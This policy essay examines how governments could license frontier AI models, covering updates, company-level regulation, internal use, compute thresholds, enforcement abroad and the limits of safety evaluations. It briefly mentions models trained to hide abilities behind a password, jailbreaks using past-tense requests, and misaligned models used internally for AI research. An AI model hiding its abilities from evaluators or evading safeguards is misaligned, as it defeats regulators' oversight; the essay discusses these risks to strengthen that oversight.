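*Certified Safe* acknowledges a serious weakness: a company could get a certificate for one model and release another. Researchers have shown that developers can make a model hide its abilities unless the user enters a password, so a dishonest developer could submit a model that only seems weak. Under the plan, a government could begin by requiring approval before release and later also require it before training, when models have become more attractive to thieves.

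### When an update needs a new license

Larch will want to keep changing its model after October. In November, it trains the model to resist a new trick users have found for getting around its safeguards. In January, it gives the model extra training in programming. In February, it connects the model to software that lets it run programs without asking the user, and in March it lets the model spend ten times as long on each question. Customers also train versions of the model on their own data.

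Smith does not say which of these changes would require a new license. In a 2023 policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues call it "exceedingly difficult" to define which systems and updates a regulation covers. Part of the difficulty, they write in their longer article, is that a regulator might decide that a model falls below a danger threshold and later discover that a new tool or way of prompting takes it over.

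The agency could require a license for every change, but Larch would then have to leave its users exposed to the new trick while it waited for approval of the fix. The agency could instead exempt updates that use little additional computing power. Larch could then release the November fix quickly, but the exemption would also cover the February and March changes, which involve no training and might add more to what the model can do than the programming lessons.

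Testing what the updated model can do would be a better guide to the danger. But somebody would have to run the tests to find out whether the update needed a license, so even a minor change could be expensive. Larch could also divide a large improvement into ten small ones, each below the limit. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each version with the one it originally approved, not with the previous one.

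US aviation rules deal with a similar problem by dividing changes to an approved aircraft design into minor and major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, balance and structural strength. Engineers know how to measure these properties and why they matter for safety. AI researchers have no comparable list, so an agency would find it harder to tell Larch in advance which updates are minor.

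*Certified Safe* proposes that a developer tell the agency about a planned fix like the one in November. The developer could usually keep the model in service, though some tests would be repeated if the change was significant. Certificates would not need regular renewal, but the agency and the company would periodically retest the model using the latest methods for bringing out its abilities. This seems sensible for safety fixes. It is less suitable for the extra programming training, because Larch would be making the model more capable on purpose, and the agency might find out how much more capable only after customers already had it.

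The customers' versions also raise the question of who should apply. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls people and companies that modify somebody else's model "downstream developers". Larch might have thousands of them, so it could not realistically get a license for every version, and many of these customers would lack the money to apply. A more practical approach would be to make Larch test in advance what customers could achieve by training the model further, and limit the further training it offers if the results were worrying. *Certified Safe* would require something like this, since the tests before release would have to use any methods available to customers.

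### Regulating the company instead

A government could avoid some of these questions by licensing developers instead of models. Anderljung and colleagues allowed for this in a footnote, noting that a government could license "either the activity or the entity" at both the development and the deployment stage.

According to Guha and colleagues, a bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required companies that run generative AI platforms to get a license to operate if they had enough monthly users and sales. Their top executives would have had to certify every year that the company was following rules on matters such as disclosure, privacy and competition. Because the bill would have selected companies by their size in the market, a company with a dangerous model but few customers would not have needed a license.

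Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan make a broader case for regulating companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which they wrote before Ball joined the White House science office. They argue that many of the risks do not come from any one model, so a company could pose them even if its models passed every test. For example, a developer might protect a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful model, or an employee might sabotage the systems meant to keep the company's models under control.

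Some dangers could also come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable model without dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each might be fairly safe alone, but together they could help somebody make a weapon. Similarly, dozens or hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, although none of them would need a license individually.

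Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than pharmaceuticals, because the safety of a widely used model depends on constant monitoring. A drug that has shipped seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so it makes sense to approve the drug. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank makes a mistake, so much of the law regulates the bank. The comparison with banking is convincing for models that a company runs on its own computers, but less so for open-weight models, which the developer cannot monitor in the same way.

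Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggested rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on the relevant AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only an illustration, and a law could instead count spending on computing power alone. Most proposals for regulating models base their thresholds on training compute, which the next section discusses. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would not have to update the rule as often. A high threshold would also spare startups.

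They reject using dangerous abilities to decide who is covered, at least for now. Researchers still disagree about how to measure these abilities. More importantly, a company would have a good reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one immediately subjected it to regulation.

Under this approach, a covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in its models and how it had tested for them. It would also report major decisions that were likely to make its systems much more capable or noticeably more dangerous, whether it called the result a new model, an update or something else. Larch would only have to consider how much its February update mattered, not whether it had created a new model.

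That is an improvement, but it works better for disclosure than for licensing. If Larch wrongly decides that an update is minor, the agency gets a report late under a disclosure rule, but under a licensing rule Larch has released the update illegally. Larch would want a clear definition of a major change before taking that risk, and the agency would again face the problem that Guha and colleagues described. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that detecting new abilities and measuring their risks would remain difficult.

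In their paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say whether companies should need a license. Their examples of what the law could require range from disclosure to oversight as strict as that of nuclear power plants, which have operating licenses and continuous inspections. They endorse neither extreme and say they may disagree with each other about the details. In 2026, Ball proposed certified private auditors as an alternative to licensing. But a supporter of licensing could accept most of the paper's argument about companies and still want an agency to approve each major release.

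One objection is that a developer might split itself into several companies so that each spends less than $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that an attempt to cheat would probably be obvious.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. If a model well behind the frontier could help terrorists make a biological weapon, a rule for the biggest spenders would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge they have no very good answer. They think the leading companies would still need special rules, and society would also have to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. A license for models could in principle cover developers that spend less, but an agency would find it harder to enforce as their number grew.

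The government might also be reluctant to shut down a company by revoking its license, even after a serious violation, if hundreds of millions of people and many businesses relied on it. The company would know this. Withdrawing permission for one model would do less damage, so the threat would be more credible. A law could therefore use a company's spending to decide which companies it covers, but let the agency approve individual models and withdraw that approval. It could also cover every company that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold, a combination that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step.

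### Models used inside the company

In 2023, internal use was one of several reasons for requiring a development license. It has since become a more important reason, mainly because developers want AI to do AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will first use their most advanced future systems internally, and finds that governance of this use "appears absent." It argues that companies racing to build artificial general intelligence have an incentive to release less to the public. A model that speeds up research may be worth more to its developer if kept private than if sold.

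OpenAI's plans show how quickly this could happen. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes Altman's announcement that the company's internal goals were to have an automated AI research "intern" running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Using a model for research can create risks that outlast the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that creates new models, updates old ones or monitors its own security with a model whose goals differ dangerously from the developer's. The model's faults could then spread to systems that would otherwise have been safe. The public would never have used the original model, so an agency that examined only releases would not have tested it.

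Larch finished training its model in August and began selling it in October. The training license covered how Larch built the model, and the release license covered what it offered to customers. In September, Larch's engineers could have used the model to design its successor without clearly needing either license. A slow or strict review would lengthen this gap between training and release, because Larch would have a finished model that it could use internally but not sell. When OpenAI shelved its newest model in 2026 after worrying tests, a release license would not have affected whether the company could keep using the model internally.

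A license could cover internal use explicitly. *Certified Safe* treats it as one of several kinds of deployment, each with its own requirements. A model used only by trusted employees, for example, might need fewer tests for bias than one for the general public. These requirements would be hard to enforce because a company could secretly copy a model and give it to its engineers as soon as the training supervised by the agency ended. The agency would know that the model existed, but it might have to depend on whistleblowers to learn how it was being used. *Certified Safe* recommends protecting whistleblowers and possibly rewarding them. In the Volkswagen case, an employee was the first to tell regulators about the devices the company used to cheat on emissions tests.

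Governments have so far adopted less demanding rules. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, but according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, it only "hints at" internal deployment for that purpose. Developers have also included thresholds for automated AI research in their own safety policies. None of these measures requires a company to get government permission before using a model internally.

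Much of the recent research is also about information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) covers what existing rules miss, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) discusses what companies should reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report major new abilities in any model they are training, storing or deploying, even if they never release it. This is a strong practical reason to regulate the company, because the agency could ask questions before a product launch.

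Requiring permission for internal use would be harder than requiring reports. Larch's engineers have to use the model to test it, and asking it to fix a real bug is both a test and useful work. If they needed a license for that, they could not gather the evidence they need to apply for one. The law could allow limited testing and require a license before the model took on a regular role in research, but the agency would then need to know much about what Larch's engineers do every day.

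## Which models need a license, and what happens as training gets cheaper

A license requirement for every AI model would apply even to students' homework projects, so most proposals cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Several laws that regulate frontier models without licensing them also use a compute threshold. Such a threshold is easy to apply, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a threshold that suits the danger when a law passes may be too high two years later.

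### Counting operations

A developer can calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by how long they will run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At full speed, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations (FLOP). Real training runs take longer because chips are idle part of the time, waiting for data.

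Larch, the imaginary developer in the previous section, could do this calculation before applying for a training license in January, when it had no model to test. The cloud provider could check the total against its own records without learning how Larch designed the model. Larch would also gain little by cutting its computation to stay under the threshold, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model.

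A compute threshold exempts small developers without anyone having to define "small developer." Helen Toner and Timothy Fist noted in 2023 that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, far more than a startup or university laboratory could usually spend. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and Fist was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security. They had held workshops that summer on how to define and regulate frontier AI, with staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors.

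The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. It required developers to tell the government about planned training runs, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

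California's Senate Bill 53 also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws and a similar one in Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the Californian law as leaving companies to design their own safety practices while letting government bodies check the companies' claims.

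None of these rules makes a developer wait for permission, so if a threshold is too low, a company with a harmless model only has to do some paperwork. Under a licensing law, the same error could delay the model's release.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defend compute thresholds for the limited purpose of bringing a model to the regulator's attention and making its developer study the risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator could impose some precautions on every model above the threshold, but should be able to lift any that prove unnecessary. In a licensing system, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would lead the regulator to examine Larch's model, but the regulator could not refuse a license on that basis alone.

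Sara Hooker thinks compute is too unreliable even as a starting point. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker argued in 2024 that risk has no stable relationship to training compute and doesn't always rise with it, and that much of what a model can do depends on how people use it after training. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised some relevant problems but had described the existing regulations inaccurately. Those regulations mostly use compute to decide who must report and run tests, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

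Their reply described the law fairly, but evidence since then has favored Hooker's position. In 2024 Heim and Koessler suggested counting only the compute used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages usually added about 1 percent to the computation, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of involving large models. They recognized that these stages could improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would.

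One of the later stages is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures in December 2026 that show how much it can add to a model's capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. On Anthropic's index of capability tests, they scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The test settings varied, so small differences may mean little, but a regulator who looked only at pretraining would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

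A law can also count the later stages of training, as the EU and California do. Inference, the computation a model performs each time it answers a question, is harder to deal with. Ansari suggests that an ability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that tries many times or reasons at length before it answers. The EU's threshold and the revoked US order both ignore inference. Legislators wrote such rules assuming that more pretraining was the path to better models, but Caputo (2025) already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers had started to look for other ways to improve them.

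Ansari still considers training compute useful for initial screening, as do most of the researchers he cites, and Heim and Koessler take a similar position. But screening only works if it misses few dangerous models. A regulator can correct a false alarm by examining the model, but it never examines models that fall below the threshold.

### Abilities, revenue and research budgets

A law could instead require a license for any model that can do certain dangerous things. Toner and Fist's list of possible criteria includes scores on standard tests, including tests for specific dangerous abilities. This threshold would not go out of date as training got cheaper, since a model that can break into a power company's network is just as dangerous if it cost little to train.

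But Larch would find out whether it needed a training license only after training the model. The score would also depend on how the agency ran the test. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that models need more computation for tasks that take people longer. A fixed limit on computation therefore cuts a model off on the longest tasks first, and can make it look less capable than it is. The law would have to specify the computation limit as well as the score.

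Regulators could also adjust the compute figure for progress in training methods. If Larch uses 10^25 FLOP and its methods are four times as efficient as those of a chosen base year, its "effective compute" is 4 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than the raw total, but much harder to measure. Larch's training methods are also among its most valuable secrets, and the cloud provider could not work out their efficiency from electricity use.

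AI companies are having a similar argument about voluntary limits. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each developer adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone might encourage developers to do more of it, which has its own risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to developing its successors.

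Financial thresholds are much easier to check. Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, which is presumably why California uses it to decide who bears the heaviest duties. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A revenue threshold, like the test of users and sales in Warren and Graham's bill, could miss a company that gives its models away or a well-funded developer that has not sold anything yet.

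Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold for research spending, part of their argument for regulating companies, would cover such a developer earlier and count the thousands of experiments that precede a large training run. An agency could also measure this research in computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish audited figures for how much of their computing power goes to customers, safety work and research into new capabilities. In their example, capabilities research takes 64 percent. They want to cap that share to slow AI development, but an agency could use the same audits to decide which companies need a license.

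Toner and Fist describe two ways to combine these criteria. A law could start with a very high compute threshold and use other criteria to add particular models, or it could cover many models and let developers apply for an exemption. US copyright law takes the second approach with websites, which can escape liability for what their users post by following certain rules. That works because a website can stay online in the meantime. A developer that needed a license would have to wait for its exemption, so a high threshold with a power to add models seems better suited to licensing.

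### A moving frontier or a fixed danger

Toner and Fist point out that people use "frontier model" in two senses. It can mean a model at the edge of what AI can currently do, so the frontier moves as the field advances. It can also mean any model above a certain level of risk, a category that eventually includes models far behind the best. Anderljung and colleagues used the second sense, defining frontier models by their possible dangers.

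Toner and Fist prefer a definition that covers only the most advanced models at any given time, because nobody knows what the newest models will be able to do and governments need to find out. The number of developers to supervise would also stay small. But a model that needed a license in 2026 might not need one in 2028, even though it could still do everything that had worried the regulator. To accept that, Congress would have to believe either that the regulator had shown the model to be safe or that society had learned to cope with it.

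If a law is to keep covering the same dangerous abilities, its compute threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^25 in about 15 months and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A model with an ability that only just meets California's threshold of 10^26 today could therefore be trained below the EU's threshold of 10^25 early in 2028.

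The result depends heavily on the rate of progress. The table compares Ho and colleagues' estimate with a rate half as high and with the slower progress in image recognition between 2012 and 2019. In that period, the compute needed to train a system of the same quality fell by a factor of 44, or about 1.72 per year.

| Improvement in efficiency per year | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
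|---|---|---|
| 1.72 times | 3.4 × 10^25 | 4 years 3 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 years 1 month |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1 year 3 months |

Nobody knows precisely how fast training efficiency is improving. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which simulates how AI might speed up AI research, finds that efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in its results. Small developers may also benefit less than the average rate implies. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help most in very large training runs. He gives an invented example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one 4 times as efficient. Companies also keep some of their best methods secret, at least for a while.

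Even so, a threshold lowered to keep covering equally dangerous models would soon apply to a great many developers. Heim and Koessler report that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If the largest run uses 10^26 FLOP today and that growth continues, the largest run in two years will use 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a threshold tied to a fixed level of ability would by then have fallen to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than one five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest run.

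Heim and Koessler would lower a threshold to keep up with more efficient training, but raise it if models just above it proved to be safe or if it started to burden companies that could not afford to comply. They would also consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well society could withstand an attack. These considerations are reasonable, but an agency could not put them into a formula, and every change to the threshold would affect which companies had to apply for a license.

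More efficient training is already a practical problem for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In his December 2026 article, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with less compute than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If the United States had required a license for every model above 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without one.

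The word "most" allows for exceptions, which may include the company's strongest models. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, made this point in reply to backslashN and added that the consequences depend on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If the exceptions are the models that most need examining, a threshold of 10^26 would still cover them in 2026. Anthropic's disclosure is a better argument for covering every company that has trained at least one model above the threshold, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, because that would also cover the company's other models.

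### Enforcement when training is cheap

Falling costs are central to the best-known argument that licensing could not work. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a criminal can train a model without applying for a license. The government would therefore have to monitor data centers, for instance by making them report any customer who uses more than a certain amount of computing power. As training got cheaper, it would have to monitor smaller and smaller customers in more and more countries. They expected this to require "increasingly draconian surveillance".

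Their main example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, which its developer trained on 384 A100 chips for 60 days. They estimated that such a model would cost less than $1 million to train, and listed the price of renting one chip from Amazon as $1.44 to $4.10 an hour. At those prices, the 552,960 chip-hours of training (384 × 60 × 24) would cost between about $800,000 and $2.3 million. Their estimate is therefore right only if the developer paid less than about $1.81 per chip-hour. This is plausible because, as they mention, large customers usually get a discount. A cost of $2 million would hardly change the argument.

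More importantly, Falcon was not a frontier model. At full speed, its chips could have performed about 6 × 10^23 operations, roughly 160 times fewer than 10^26. A license for the largest training runs would not have covered Falcon. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that such a license might be more feasible, but thought it would still require extraordinary government powers unless every capable developer chose to comply, and would "at most, buy a few years of time."

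At the rental rates they quote, and with chips at full speed, 10^26 FLOP would cost between about $130 million and $365 million. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the cost of training an equally capable model falls to $1 million after about three years, even if chips get no cheaper. Monitoring gets harder at the same rate. Today a monitor has to look for roughly 10,000 A100s running for a year. After two years of such improvement, a cluster the size of Falcon's could train an equally capable model in about nine months.

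Compute monitoring can work well while training runs are large. Cloud companies already know who their biggest customers are. Toner and Fist suggest that the companies verify these customers' identities, as banks do, and require them to say how they will use the chips. According to Ansari, Lennart Heim and other researchers go further and want cloud companies to keep records, verify what developers tell the government, and help enforce the rules.

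Customers could divide a training run among several cloud companies to avoid attention. Toner and Fist compare this to people splitting up their bank transactions because US banks have to report any above $10,000. They also worry that strict rules for large clusters of advanced chips would drive developers to older or more scattered chips, which would be harder to monitor. Regulators would need to combine records from different companies, and they could not focus only on famous developers, because the leading AI companies probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to the research group Epoch AI.

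Most of the rest presumably does ordinary, harmless work, so inspecting all of it would expose many businesses' activities to find very few violations. Government monitoring of how people use models as well would intrude much more on private life. Ansari notes that checking individual queries raises greater privacy problems than checking training runs. He also finds that none of the 20 methods he examined for controlling AI after training would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself.

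### What the delay would be worth

Three years later, Kapoor and Narayanan have proved right about costs. Progress in language models seems to have been much faster than in their image-recognition example. But few people need to train a powerful model, because they can download one. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model on an index of hacking ability in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

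So even if training a dangerous model stays expensive for another three years, a license for the leading American companies might delay public access to its abilities by only about half a year. Some of that delay would happen without a license, because open-weight models already lag behind the leading ones. A US agency could refuse to let an American developer publish a model's parameters, as Matheny wanted, but people could download a similar Chinese model some months later.

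Lowering the threshold to cover followers would help only where the law applies. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer six and a half months behind needs about 38 percent of the leader's compute to match its model. A threshold of 10^26 that just covered the leader's model would have to fall to 3.8 × 10^25 to cover the follower's. That is not a very large change, and the follower might well be a large company that a regulator could easily find, but it may be in another country.

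Supporters of licensing can answer that the first appearance of an ability matters most. Toner and Fist expect new abilities to appear first in models that need enormous amounts of computation, if AI development continues along the same lines. Those models come from a handful of companies with known addresses, large data centers and much to lose by breaking the law. Kapoor and Narayanan's criminal who ignores the licensing law could only train a cheap copy later, after one of these companies had created the ability.

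A government that examined the first model would therefore get a warning. Suppose Larch's model can find serious flaws in the software that hospitals use. If the agency learns this before the release, it can have Larch give the model to the software makers first, so they can fix many of the flaws before a free model with the same ability appears. Six months would be useful for that, but less useful against a model that helped people design a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine could take much longer.

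A few years might similarly be worth having, but they would be worth little if governments didn't use them to prepare. This part of the dispute is therefore as much about how quickly society can prepare as about AI. Through a duty to report test results, the government would learn of the same flaws without making Larch wait for a decision, so a supporter of licensing also has to show that a license would provide more warning than such a duty.

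### Developers in other countries

A country's licensing law can cover foreign companies that sell to its residents. The EU's AI Act already applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe. It is much harder to control a foreign developer that puts a model online for anyone to download, or one that works for its own government.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed extending common standards abroad through an international organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To be certified, a country would have to show that its own regulator enforced agreed minimum standards. Member countries would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and would restrict exports of AI chips to them. The proposal drew on international aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering bodies, which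 also set standards for countries and leave enforcement to national authorities.

This would give a government a reason to regulate its developers even if it cared little about AI safety. An agency in Washington could rely on a certified country's regulator instead of placing inspectors in every foreign data center, but it would still need a way to tell whether that regulator was doing its job.

Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, lists "certifying compliant actors" among the methods that worked for earlier technologies but will not work for AI (*Regulating AI Development*, 2026). Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and count uranium. Even a biological weapons program may have to order unusual DNA or test its product on animals. But Koonin writes that training a 70-billion-parameter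 model on rented chips looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast.

Koonin's argument is convincing for models of that size, but less so for the largest training runs, which need many thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors might not be able to tell what such a data center was doing, but they would know where it was and could ask. The argument gets stronger as training becomes more efficient, because developers can then produce the same abilities on clusters that are easier to hide.

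Koonin's second objection is that countries abandon agreements when compliance becomes burdensome. He compares AI with greenhouse gases, where governments have repeatedly missed the targets they agreed to, and thinks the temptation to cheat would be greater because AI also brings military power. Democracies with open research would comply while authoritarian states could pretend to, so the treaty would hold back the countries he most wants in the lead.

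Trade restrictions are meant to change this calculation. They would most affect countries that need foreign chips and export markets, and would have less effect on a large country that made its own chips and considered AI vital to its security. An uncertified country that lost its export trade in AI products could also still publish an open-weight model online, and customs officers couldn't stop people in every certified country from downloading and using it.

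Koonin also expects companies to move if regulation becomes intolerable. He argues that banks accept close supervision because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, none of which an AI company needs. But a frontier developer needs huge data centers, advanced chips and customers. If it moved abroad, a law covering sales to Americans would still apply to it, and the US government could restrict its supply of chips. A company that made its models open-weight would be harder to control, though it would give up much of the income that funds its next model.

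Koonin would instead make American developers keep detailed records of their models' abilities, test results and accidents, and show them confidentially to a government body. He would not require approval before release, and he would limit international agreements to narrow uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons. He also wants the government to invest in protecting critical infrastructure, because he assumes dangerous models will become widely available whatever the United States does. Supporters of licensing want much the same protection, and they hope to put it in place in the months between a model's first examination and the appearance of a free copy.

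## What the applicant must prove, and whether it can be proved

The months between a model's first examination and the arrival of a free copy are useful only if the examination finds the danger. Most licensing proposals would require the developer to supply the evidence, as a drug company does. Researchers disagree about whether any evidence available today could show that a frontier model is safe. If it can't, critics see a reason to give up on licensing, while some supporters would make the applicant bear the consequences of the uncertainty.

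### The evidence a developer could submit

Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, has trained its model and applies to release it. It would probably start with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that would enable severe harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually run them. Larch lists the ways its model could cause harm, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen. It can't ask anyone to make a real pathogen, so it designs safer "proxy" tasks that need similar skills, and its staff try to get the model to do them. Other evaluations measure how much the model improves people's performance at a harmful task.

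If the model fails the proxy tasks, Larch has learned that its staff could not get the model to do them with the methods and time they had. To conclude that the model is harmless, Larch must also assume that its staff thought of every important danger, and that nobody can do a real task without being able to do its proxy.

Tests of safeguards examine whether Larch's protections keep users away from a dangerous ability if the model has one. Larch might hire a red team, a group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) see an advantage over standard tests because a red team can adapt its attacks to the particular model. But the results depend on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available. If the team fails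 to get through, Larch still can't rule out that other attackers may succeed, even with a simple method. For example, researchers have bypassed safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Security inspectors would examine Larch's computer systems, its checks on employees and the physical protection of its data center. They would have more published guidance to follow than the people testing the model, because cybersecurity agencies already issue guidance that Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, think could apply to AI developers. A pass would show that Larch had certain protections in place at the time of the inspection, but not that they would stop a foreign intelligence service. A well-guarded model can also still be dangerous when paying customers use it.

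Finally, Larch could combine all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Larch might argue that the model cannot help anyone design a pathogen. If the tests don't support that, it might argue that safeguards stop users from getting such help and that thieves could not steal a copy that lacks those safeguards. Acceptance would mean that the agency's reviewers found the argument convincing for the stated use. They may have missed a false assumption, but Larch would have had to write its assumptions down, so others could challenge them.

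### Testing a product with no fixed use

Guha and colleagues argue that approval standards work best when the regulator knows how people will use the product. They give the example of car regulators, who run crash tests that resemble common accidents. Foundation models are "taskless", because developers train them to learn general patterns and customers find the uses later. An agency could test Larch's model on medicine, law and programming and still miss the use that hurts people.

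Choosing the right test is hard even for products with an obvious purpose. Guha and colleagues cite a report suggesting that crash tests with dummies modeled on men's bodies may help explain why women are less safe in real crashes. The FDA knows what a medical AI system is for, but they warn that such a system can still perform noticeably worse with a new group of patients or as conditions change over time.

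Supporters of licensing can reply that the agency would not have to certify the model for every use. Most proposals are about a short list of severe harms, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and an agency can design tests for those. This answers much of the objection, but a license would then cover only the listed harms. Larch's model would have passed those tests, and Carpenter and Ezell's warning about harms nobody has thought of would still apply.

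A second objection applies even if the agency cares about only one harm. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that the danger usually depends on where and how people use a model. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might be an ordinary message about a project deadline. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

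They think biology is similar. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about growing cells and handling materials, as many legitimate researchers do. If a license required Larch to prove that its model could never help such a person, Larch would have to make the model refuse to help with any bioengineering.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument mainly to misuse and say it is weaker for accidents. They also make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They would put most defenses outside the model, for example in email scanners, and judge a release by how much risk it adds to what people can already do. In early 2024 they thought open models added little risk when used to find software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to make sexual images of people without their consent. Models have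 since become far better at hacking, so the judgment about software flaws needs redoing.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the wider system or the place where people use it, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind. This seems right, and it suggests that an agency should license a plan for releasing a model, including who gets access and how the developer will watch for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think monitoring is much easier than building safety into a model. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, while the model has to judge each request with little context. An open-weight release would come without this monitoring, so the agency would have to rely much more on what the model itself could do.

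### Why a failed attempt proves little

A test can show that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but a failed test does not show that it is unable, because the testers may have used the wrong method. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In a test called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the software flaws of one common type. When researchers on another project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

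An official who saw only the first result might have licensed the model, believing it was bad at hacking. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out the model's full abilities.

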